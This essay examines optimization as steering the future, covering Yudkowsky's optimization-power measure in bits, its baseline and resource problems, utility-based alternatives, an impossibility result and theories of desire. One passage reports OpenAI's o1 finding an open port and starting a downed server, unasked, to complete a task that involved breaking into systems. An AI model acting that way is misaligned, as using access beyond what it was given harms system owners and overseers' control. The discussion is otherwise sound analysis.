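# Optimization as steering the future: desires, optimizers and what happens when their target futures conflict

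## What does it mean to say that an agent steers the future?

In mathematics and engineering, to optimize is to search for the option that scores best on some measure, such as the lightest beam that will carry a given load. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them, often use the word more broadly, to describe an agent pushing the future towards outcomes it prefers. This definition covers people and firms as well as machines.

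Suppose a woman owns an empty plot and wants a house on it. Left alone, the plot will fill with brambles. She takes out a loan, quarrels with the planning office, replaces a builder who goes bankrupt, and two years later the house stands. Someone who knew how much she wanted the house and how capable she was might have bet that she would get it, even though nobody could have listed those steps in advance.

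### Outcomes, preferences and targets

An *outcome* is a way the world, or the part of it under discussion, could turn out. Three possible outcomes for the plot are that in five years it is still bare, has a cabin on it, or has a full-sized house on it. An agent's *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. The owner ranks the bare plot last, the cabin above it and the house first. Outcomes can also tie, as a red front door and a green one might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual conditions on such a ranking: the agent can compare any two outcomes, and the comparisons never run in a circle.

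A ranking is enough if she can simply pick an outcome, but not if she has to gamble. Suppose one builder is certain to deliver the cabin, while another offers the full house but has only a 60 percent chance of finishing it. If he fails, her money is gone and the plot stays bare. If we number the bare plot, the cabin and the house 0, 1 and 2, the risky builder looks better, with an average of 1.2 against 1 for the cabin. Numbering them 0, 1.5 and 2 keeps the same ranking but makes the cabin the better choice, at 1.5 against 1.2.

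A *utility function* settles the matter by assigning outcomes numbers that reflect both their order and how much better one is than another. The standard way to find the numbers is to offer lotteries. We ask her what chance of the house, with the bare plot otherwise, she would consider exactly as good as a guaranteed cabin. If she answers three in four, the cabin is worth 0.75 on a scale where the bare plot is 0 and the house is 1. The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. The risky builder has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is less than 0.75, so she takes the cabin. Her brother might rank the three outcomes in the same order but consider the cabin only as good as a three in ten chance of the house. The cabin is then worth 0.3 to him, so he hires the risky builder.

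The ends of the scale are arbitrary. If it ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, her cabin would score 4 instead of 0.75, and she should still make the same choices. For the same reason, we can't conclude from her 0.75 and her brother's 0.3 that she would enjoy the cabin more than he would.

The *target* is the set of outcomes towards which an agent steers. It rarely contains only one outcome, since the owner would accept any of an enormous number of different houses. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pictures all possible outcomes inside a circle, with more preferred outcomes nearer the centre and equally preferred ones on the same ring. An agent with good aim achieves an outcome near the centre. *Steering* means making outcomes higher in one's preference ordering more likely than they would otherwise have been,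 and an *optimizer* is any agent or process that steers.

In the same post, Yudkowsky argues that someone who drives to the supermarket is really aiming at a region of possible futures in which they do not starve. If they learned that the shelves were empty, they would stay at home, even though the building would still be in the same place. Will Pearson objected in the comments that people often go to the supermarket on Saturday because they always go on Saturday. That seems right, if incomplete, and it means that a trip that looks like steering may be partly a habit formed by steering done years earlier.

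### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's fullest short statement of the idea is *Optimization* (2008), which begins with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would make a vehicle. Try a random arrangement at every tick of the shortest interval physics has a use for, and many ages of the universe would pass before so much as a wagon turned up. Even among working cars made of the same atoms, most would be worse than the Corolla: shuffle the parts of the air conditioner and the result is nearly always a car without air conditioning. Better cars are possible too, so Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimized but not optimal. Its designers had to hit a tiny target to get a car at all. (The rarity of results at least as good as the one reached also gives him a measure of how strongly a process steers,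 in bits.)

This argument does not need a designer, though Yudkowsky reports that audiences tend to hear creationism in it, which is a fair worry. A rabbit would almost never fall out of a box of shaken atoms, so something other than shaking produced it. Natural selection is such a process, since it keeps some chance mutations and discards others. This is one reason Yudkowsky prefers the phrase "optimization process" to "optimizer". His other reason is that the work is often spread beyond a single agent. He remarked in reply to a reader that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Likewise, the woman with the plot did not invent mortar, so it would be odd to credit her alone with everything it took to turn a heap of clay into a bedroom.

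The car example shows that steered results are rare. Yudkowsky's other main example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, shows how they can be predicted. A person playing Deep Blue can confidently predict that it will win, but cannot predict its moves or the final position. To predict where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, one has to follow every collision. Yudkowsky proposes that it is useful to think of a process as optimizing when one can predict what will happen better from its goals than by trying to work out its internal state and exact actions.

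It is important to distinguish a machine's goals from those of its builders. In *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to a later book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Deep Blue's engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion inside IBM, while the machine searched through chess moves and steered the board. Anyone who confused the machine's goals with the engineers' would expect Deep Blue to care about their careers.

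A forecast of this kind requires knowledge about the agent. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, describes a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. That confidence is justified only if the visitor knows that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

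One reader objected that everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though its path is hopeless to calculate, and yet gravity is not intelligent. The best answer is that steering shows in what happens after an obstacle appears. If the hole is blocked, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who meets a closed road finds another way to the airport. An observer who watches only one undisturbed run may never see this difference.

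### An earlier account of purpose

The idea of describing behaviour by where it ends up, with little reference to the mechanism inside, is older than the discussion of AI alignment. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as aiming at a goal, meaning a final condition that the behaving object reaches in relation to something else. According to Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

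Its examples are still good. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but nothing in the gun itself seeks the target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has its purpose built in. It works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to measure its error and acting to reduce it. Rosenblueth and his co-authors applied the same analysis to a person lifting a glass of water. The person chooses the purpose, and the movement follows without their ordering certain muscles to contract in a certain sequence. This is the Deep Blue asymmetry from the point of view of the one steering. Feedback can also fail if each correction overshoots by more than the last, so that a machine swings ever wider and misses. The essay compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as the glass nears the mouth.

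Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was vague. It also covers less than Yudkowsky's. A torpedo has a goal and a distance from that goal, but no ranking of the other possible outcomes, so the 1943 account cannot describe what an agent would settle for or which risks it would take.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* defines intelligence by the work it does, as people define engines. A rocket and a hamster wheel both count as engines, though they have little in common inside. On this view, intelligence does two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it.

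Predictions can be scored, but it takes some work to find a good scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue. If her reward is proportional to the probability she gave to the true outcome, she does best by exaggerating. Claiming 100 percent for blue earns her 0.8 on average, while honestly reporting 80 percent for blue and 20 percent for not blue earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term, but the conclusion still holds.) If her reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, she does best by reporting honestly. Some other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithmic rule gives the same total score whether one asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately.

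Two minds that start with the same information will tend to make the same predictions as they improve, because both are checked against the same reality. For example, any competent system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black rather than plaid, whatever its design.

Getting better at steering does not make agents' destinations converge. Two equally skilled generals may pursue opposite ends in the same war. Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Alice has steered badly and Bob has steered well, but an observer who does not know their tastes cannot judge either of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, drawing on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, roughly, any efficient pursuer of outcomes can be described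 by its probabilities and a utility function, but the theorem does not specify which utility function. They conclude that more data and computing power may well correct an AI system's mistaken predictions, but will not by themselves move its destination closer to what people want.

The distinction between prediction and steering is not sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that much of the skill of steering is the same whatever the goal. A driving instructor, for example, can teach someone without knowing where they will want to go. Good prediction also often requires some steering first. To find out whether the ground will bear a house, a landowner has to get a drilling rig onto the plot, which takes money, planning and a change of plan when the rig gets stuck in the mud.

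*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, questions whether steering belongs in the definition of "intelligence", since including it makes it a tautology that intelligent systems shape the world. The review notes that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps predicts a journey time but cannot clear the traffic. The objection is fair as a point about the word, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between predicting and steering. The review relies on that distinction when it says that Google Maps only predicts.

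Whether a machine steers the future then depends on the machine. The review says that language models "have no ability to act in the world" and credits the planning in AI agents to conventional software built around the model. One of the book's examples counts against this. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but one of the servers was not running. The model found an open port and started the server, which nobody had trained or asked it to do, and then finished the job.

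### Two claims

Whether desires about outcomes make an agent an optimizer depends on what "desire" means. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. In this sense, an agent with desires is an optimizer almost by definition. But in the everyday sense, a person can want a house for thirty years without trying to get one, so a desire makes an agent an optimizer only if something leads the agent to act on it.

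The second claim is that optimizers with different targets affect one another's success. Suppose a neighbour wants the plot to stay a meadow. Whether the house gets built now depends on his skill as well as the owner's, and she may have to settle for a cabin behind a hedge. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky expects even an intelligent agent to lose against a powerful enemy, but to "lose less badly" than a stupid one. An optimizer with a different target can also help. The bricklayer wants to be paid by Friday, so he builds the walls faster.

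## How can the strength of steering be measured?

Getting a house built on an overgrown plot takes more steering than buying milk. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the difference using only the agent's preference ordering and a list of the possible outcomes. The measure starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached, including that one. The agent's *optimization power* in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction.

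Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the agent has hit a target that covers 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the possibilities. The reciprocal is 256, which is 2<sup>8</sup>, so the score is 8 bits. Each extra bit means a target half the size, so the best outcome would score 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit and the worst 0.

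Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw fractions can be extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the scores for unrelated tasks. If the owner finds a builder in the best quarter of those available (2 bits) and a loan in the best eighth (3 bits), random picks would match both results only once in 32 tries, which is 5 bits.

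Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so the general version replaces counting with probability:

optimization power of *x* = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Here *P* is the *baseline*, the probabilities of outcomes assumed without steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, explains that a score of 2 bits means an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance of happening without steering.

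Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One reader of his post pointed out that we must also consider how likely the result would be if an optimizer were present. If any optimizer that might be around would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was involved, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

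### Entropy and what the agent cares about

Physicists measure disorder as entropy, which also comes in bits, and under the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of a closed system does not fall. To explain how an agent can still put the world in order, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives. Nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0. An agent can force it to 1, but must then move one bit of entropy somewhere else, for example by sending a photon of waste heat into space. Total entropy has not fallen, but the agent cares a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so relative to its preferences the world has become more orderly.

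The same goes for the plot, where the bricks end up in neat rows while the kiln and the diggers heat the air. If the owner cared as much about the exact motion of every molecule of warm air as about her walls, building would gain her nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that optimization is possible only because agents care about some variables much more than others.

This measure resembles entropy, but its scores shouldn't be combined the way entropies are. Among sixteen equally likely outcomes, the best scores 4 bits and the fourth best scores 2. An agent that gets one or the other by coin toss averages 3 bits. The usual rule for combining entropies would add another bit for the uncertainty about the coin. The gamble would then wrongly score as high as a guaranteed best outcome, even though it gives the fourth-best outcome half the time.

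### Compared with what?

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose we list three outcomes for the plot (bare, cabin, house) and treat them as equally likely. The house is then one outcome in three and scores 1.6 bits. If we split "bare" into a thousand outcomes according to the number of brambles, and still treat all outcomes as equally likely, the house is one in 1,002 and scores 10 bits, though the owner has done nothing different.

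Weighting outcomes by their probability removes this trick, since dividing the bare plot into a thousand kinds doesn't change its total probability. But her score then depends on what would have happened without her. If she had owned the plot and done nothing, a house might have had a 1 percent chance of appearing, which gives her a score of 6.6 bits. If she had never bought it, a developer might have, with an even chance of building a house, which gives her a score of 1 bit. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests comparing agents with a fixed reference agent, such as one that never interferes. This makes the comparison consistent, but somebody still has to choose the reference agent.

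A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher than pressing the second when measured against all possible states of the world, but scores 1 bit when measured against a monkey hitting one of the two buttons at random. The same reader noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thought that finding the right default probabilities was more or less the whole problem.

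Another reader, Garrett Baker, worried that the measure depends on what the observer knows. The better someone understands a machine, the less its results surprise them, so nothing would be an optimizer to an observer who knew everything. The reply in the thread was that the measure should use how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, which doesn't change when the observer knows one is present. I think this reply works, but it means that the measure can score an optimizer someone has already picked out and is a poor tool for finding one. In the case of the friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a strange city, the visitor has to get a baseline by imagining the car turning at random while everything else about the city stays the same. To do that, the visitor must already know which part of the world is the driver.

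People often use a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find it. He thinks this is one reason people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress. They were comparing machines with a competent person, but the same machines would have scored well against random noise.

Measuring steering also requires choosing a date at which to judge the outcome. The house scores well after two years but badly after three if it burns down in the third, and these results can't be averaged because a ranking gives only the order of outcomes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats the date as another free choice. Alex Altair, an alignment researcher who has worked on the concept for years, replied that only the final state matters. If the owner values having lived in the house,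 her memory of it is part of that final state.

A better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whatever baseline probabilities we assume, though the baseline does affect the size of the gap between their scores. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for judging rougher methods. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that this makes the measure useless for practical jobs such as tracking the pace of AI development.

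### Time and resources

The formula has no term for effort. Tim Tyler pointed out in the comments on *Optimization* that if time and resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, added that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the ground slopes towards it all the way, while a larger target in a smaller space can be nearly impossible to find without clues.

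*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares two tasks. One is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. The other is to find true and false values that make a long logical formula true. The tasks can be arranged so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and a solver then scores the same number of bits for each. But a pocket calculator can do the first, and nobody knows a fast general method for the second.

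The best defence in that discussion is that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. If an AI spends a year on an exhaustive search and is switched off before it finishes, it achieves nothing and its score is zero. This assumes the search reports only when it finishes, and one that reports the best option so far does better. Suppose there are 2<sup>80</sup> possible designs for a machine part and a computer tests a billion a second. Testing them all would take 38 million years. In one year it tests about 2<sup>55</sup>, and the best of those will typically score about 55 bits. A second year adds only one bit, because each extra bit requires twice as many tries. This kind of search is a useful yardstick for skill, because a clever designer gets the same 55 bits after looking at a few dozen drawings.

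Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is *efficient* if it achieves a lot with little time, computing power or material, and *cross-domain* if it works on many kinds of problem, which rules out Deep Blue. Natural selection has produced rabbits and eagles, but it is very inefficient because it can only test changes on real animals. Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

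Robin Hanson, an economist, thought it made little sense to simply divide a system's output by its inputs. He wanted to know how the output on a given task changes as each input changes, which economists call a production function. The computer that tests machine parts supports his objection. It achieves 55 bits in one year or 56 in two, so the average falls from 55 bits a year to 28, and the same program would be rated about half as intelligent for running longer.

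The terms are not standard either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "optimization power" for what Legg and Marcus Hutter define as *intelligence*, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One formal version of this averages an agent's performance over environments generated by random computer programs. This avoids tying the score to a single problem, but nobody can compute it, and it requires an assumption about how likely each environment is, so the baseline problem returns in another form.

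### Luck and wealth

Scoring a result by how unlikely it was can reward luck. Suppose a village gives each of its 1,024 inhabitants a free raffle ticket, and one of them wins a car. The winner scores 10 bits for a 1 in 1,024 result without doing anything to bring it about. The remedy is to score the action instead of the result, by averaging over everything the action might lead to. Holding a ticket has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits and otherwise scores nothing, so it averages about 0.01 bits. Yudkowsky similarly suggests measuring how rare it would be for a plan drawn from all possible plans to have such a high expected utility.

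Averaging reduces the credit for luck but does not remove it. No outcome scores below zero, so bad luck never cancels out good luck. A process that picks one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes at random averages 1.4 bits, even though it steers nothing.

Wealth is harder to exclude from the measure. Hanson commented that it was unclear what distinguished Yudkowsky's quantity from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. A neighbour who inherits a fortune and orders a finished house scores as many bits as the woman who spent two years fighting the planning office. One reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone pays clever engineers instead of designing it. This explains where the optimization came from, but not why the heir should be credited with it.

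Whether the heir's money should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. It should count if the aim is to predict whose wishes will decide what stands on the plot, but not if the aim is to compare intelligence. Yudkowsky made this distinction when a reader of *Optimization* objected that, on his account, cutting off a man's limbs would make the man less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that it would make the man less powerful, and that if he could still shape the world as he wanted, he would have to be very intelligent.

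### How much better?

The measure only ranks outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* notes that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A reader called this a virtue of the measure. If half of all solutions are already 99 percent as good as the best, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits add little because the problem leaves little to gain.

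That reply works for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles, which cannot be compared using a ranking of outcomes alone. Since most real environments involve chance, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that anyone who starts with a ranking will eventually need numerical values. Altair disagrees. He thinks natural selection needs only an ordering to climb, and that utilities become necessary only for an agent that has to choose between risky actions.

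Averaging the bits gives an answer, but it brings in a utility function that nobody chose. Take the owner's choice between the certain cabin, worth 0.75 to her, and the risky builder, who has a 60 percent chance of finishing a house worth 1. Suppose that the plot, if left to chance, would stay bare with probability 0.90, get a cabin with probability 0.09 and get a house with probability 0.01. The cabin then scores −log<sub>2</sub> 0.10 = 3.3 bits and the house −log<sub>2</sub> 0.01 = 6.6 bits. The risky builder averages 0.6 × 6.6, or about 4.0 bits, and beats the cabin. By her own utilities, however, the cabin is better, because it is worth 0.75 and the risky builder only 0.6. The house scores twice as many bits as the cabin because houses are rare, which has nothing to do with how much she wants one.

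### Measures that use utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this. One attempt measures utilities relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The score is −log<sub>2</sub> of that share. For the plot, the baseline's expected utility is 0.09 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0775. The house contributes 0.01, or 13 percent, so reaching it scores about 3 bits. A cabin scores 0 because cabins and houses together account for all of the expected utility.

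The score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen. Inventing a terrible, impossible outcome seems to raise the score, although the review says it can push the score as low as one likes. For example, adding a volcano with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the score for the house from 3 bits to 6.6, which is Yudkowsky's original figure. The review's objection to counting impossible outcomes still stands, since an imaginary volcano should make no difference.

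John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, turns a utility function into an artificial probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. An ideal code for that distribution uses one bit less to describe an outcome for each extra unit of utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as making the average description as short as possible. The review points out that these bits are just renamed units of utility. Differences in bits therefore depend on the scale chosen for utility. The cabin beats the risky builder by 0.15 bits on the owner's scale from 0 to 1, but by 0.6 bits on a scale from 1 to 5 that describes the same preferences.

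### An impossibility result

A sequel to the review, published in August 2023, approached the problem from the other end. It listed what a good measure should do and asked whether any measure could do it all. The measure takes in the baseline probabilities, the probabilities that follow from an action, and a utility function. There are six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce small changes in the score.
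- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- So does adding the same number to all of them.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, and likewise for a biased coin.

A seventh, informal condition asks that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should reveal something that expected utility alone does not.

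Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, meets only the conditions on multiplying, adding and tossing coins. It fails the test of small changes because of ties. If the owner gradually comes to like the cabin more, the score for the house stays at 6.6 bits until she likes both equally, then drops to 3.3 bits.

The result is that any measure meeting all six formal conditions is expected utility with a new zero and a new unit. The proof is short. The coin condition means that the score must be an average of numbers attached to single outcomes. Because higher expected utility must bring a higher score, those numbers have to rank every gamble exactly as the agent's utilities do. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two sets of numbers that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero and their unit. The condition on unchanged expected utility then puts the zero at the baseline. A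 simple example is

score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility at the baseline) / (utility of the house − utility of the bare plot)

This gives 0.67 for the cabin and 0.52 for the risky builder. It matches the owner's preferences only because it repeats them. The result is not a full proof of impossibility, since the unit could depend on the baseline in some subtle way that turns out to be illuminating. The sequel calls it moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions.

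Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician working on alignment, proposed giving up the condition about coins. His measure asks for the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have produced a result at least as good. It defines the disturbance from baseline probabilities *p* to new probabilities *q* by a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = the sum over all outcomes *x* of *p*(*x*) × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

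The smallest disturbance that matches the expected utility of a guaranteed cabin, 0.75, is 1.7 bits. It gives the plot a 23 percent chance of staying bare, a 9 percent chance of a cabin and a 68 percent chance of a house. Matching the risky builder's expected utility takes 1.1 bits. If an agent lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to where it started.

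| Measure | Certain cabin | Risky builder | Leaving it to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, averaged | 3.3 bits | 4.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Share of baseline utility, averaged | 0 bits | 1.8 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Rescaled gain in expected utility | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's | 1.7 bits | 1.1 bits | 0 bits |

Garrabrant's measure seems the best of these for judging choices under risk. It gives no credit for doing nothing or for causing disturbance that brings no benefit. One reader questioned whether a measure should follow expected utility at all, giving the example of someone who wants money and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher, although the robbery is much harder to carry out. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's measure also scores the robbery lower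 if money is all the person cares about, because it measures how rare outcomes at least as good are, not how hard the chosen method was.

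## Why would having a desire about the future make an agent an optimizer?

The argument from desire to optimization has three premises:

1. To desire an outcome is, at least in part, to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about.
2. If an agent acts on that disposition, and has some ability and roughly true beliefs, the outcome becomes more likely than it would otherwise have been.
3. Making outcomes one prefers more likely is steering, and an agent that steers is an optimizer.

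The third premise only repeats the definitions, so the argument depends on the other two. In the example of the woman who wants a house on her plot, those premises are that wanting the house makes her ready to ring builders and apply for loans, and that doing these things tends to get houses built.

### Wanting and trying

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But people also want many things they aren't trying to get, so philosophers who connect desire with action usually say that a desire *disposes* people to act, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve even while it's dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and can't face going to the shop. She would try to get one if it were less trouble.

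Michael Smith, a leading defender of the action-based account of desire, holds that wanting something is being disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. If Janet wants a mango, she might try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Without the reference to belief, the account would imply that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, because she is disposed to act in a way that brings stuttering about.

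Smith also uses dispositions to explain what philosophers call *direction of fit*. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to change to fit desires. If the owner sees only brambles on her plot, she should give up any belief that there is a house there, but she can go on wanting one and now has a reason to ring a builder. On Smith's account, this difference in how the two states respond to contrary evidence makes one a belief and the other a desire. According to the encyclopedia, there is still little agreement about what the metaphor of fit literally means.

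Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), comes closest to the idea of steering. Roughly, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition contains most of the argument that desiring a future makes an agent an optimizer. If someone desires a house in this sense and her beliefs are true, the actions she is disposed to take will tend to get a house built.

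Some well-known objections to the action-based account describe people who have the disposition without the desire. The same post describes Radioman, who turns on any radio within reach because a demon planted a chip in his brain. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and is so nervous that she serves that way. These cases matter for defining desire, but they don't affect the first premise, which says only that desires come with dispositions to act. It would be false only if people could have desires without the dispositions.

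Even when a desire does make someone an optimizer, what they say they want can be a poor guide to their target. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink some milk, but leaves the milk in the fridge because it has gone off. They argue that she does want to drink milk, but that not every way of drinking it would satisfy her. Her target therefore includes only some of the outcomes in which she drinks milk. Likewise, the owner of the plot wants a house, but would not be satisfied with one that had no windows.

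### Other theories of desire

On several other theories, someone could in principle want a house without being disposed to do anything about it.

| Theory | What it is to want the house | Must she be disposed to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Being disposed to do what she believes will get it built | Yes |
| Pleasure-based | Being disposed to feel pleased if it seems to be there, and displeased if it doesn't | No |
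| Good-based | Believing the house is good, or having it appear good to her | No |
| Attention-based | Finding that her attention keeps returning to reasons for having it | No |
| Learning-based | Using the thought of the house to drive reward-based learning | No |
| Holistic | Showing enough of the usual signs of desire, including those above | No, but it counts towards wanting |

Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder both looked for desire in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. Morillo identified the system's activity with pleasure, and pleasure with desire. Schroeder argued that pleasure is only one of the system's effects, and that desire is the use of the system for learning. On his theory, a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel, as long as it learned in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this can be hard to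 accept.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau take an intermediate position. They hold that the function of a desire is to produce action, as the function of a heart is to pump blood. A desire could fail to dispose anyone to act, just as a heart sometimes fails to pump.

If one of these theories is right, the first premise is false as a statement of what desire *is*, but it could still be true of people. Morillo and Schroeder both think that the reward system causes action in humans, though it might not in some other creature. The argument would then work for humans and animals with similar brains. Before applying it to an unfamiliar creature or machine, we would have to check that its desires were connected to its actions.

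### The weather watchers

Galen Strawson invented the weather watchers to show that a creature can have desires without any disposition to act. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description of them as intelligent creatures, with thoughts and emotions, that live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. A watcher that hopes for sun is pleased when the clouds part, and Strawson thinks this is enough to count as wanting sun. Some people with brain injuries may be in a similar position.

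A defender of the action-based account can reply that the watchers do have dispositions to act, since they would act if they had limbs and some way to move the clouds. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, thinks this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. He agrees with Strawson that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would applaud if somebody arranged it into an opera lover.

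Milligan adds that the triggering conditions can't include changes in an agent's beliefs about what is desirable. Otherwise Gandhi would have had a disposition to mass murder, because he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable. Milligan also excludes changes in beliefs about which actions would work, but this seems too strict. A thirsty guest who doesn't know where the kitchen is isn't disposed to go through any particular door, but she is surely disposed to get water, and will do so as soon as someone tells her where it is.

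Milligan would say that the guest doesn't have the disposition, only a disposition to acquire it. He says Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, treats this distinction as a quibble. Milligan replies that it matters when we judge character, because a murderous disposition is worse than a weakness that might lead to one. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting is not fundamentally a disposition to act, but finds little argument for Strawson's claim that wanting is more closely tied to pleasure.

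The watchers don't steer on either view, because nothing they want affects the weather. But the dispute would matter if an engineer gave each watcher a working arm and a lever that moves clouds. If Smith is right, a watcher that wants sun and knows what the lever does will start pulling it, whereas if Strawson is right, the watcher could want sun just as much without pulling it.

### Wishes, the past and other people's exams

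Humans also have desires they can do nothing about. Milligan's list includes wanting to fly like a bird, wanting the past to have been different and wanting something to be happening on a distant planet. Milligan argues that such cases can be real desires, against the objection that they are only wishes, a weaker relative of desire. In one example, a man's best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on another planet is water. The man has no interest in the substance, but he badly wants his friend to be right, so he really does want the substance to be water, even though he can do nothing about it. Milligan calls this "borrowed seriousness".

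Grief is harder to dismiss as whimsical, since the bereaved want the dead person back more than almost anything. Milligan grants that they are disposed to act, but not in ways that would achieve what they want. Nobody in these cases steers towards what they desire. But the argument concerns desires about the future, so desires about the past are not counterexamples. Nor is the man who hopes that the substance is water, since he can't change what it is made of.

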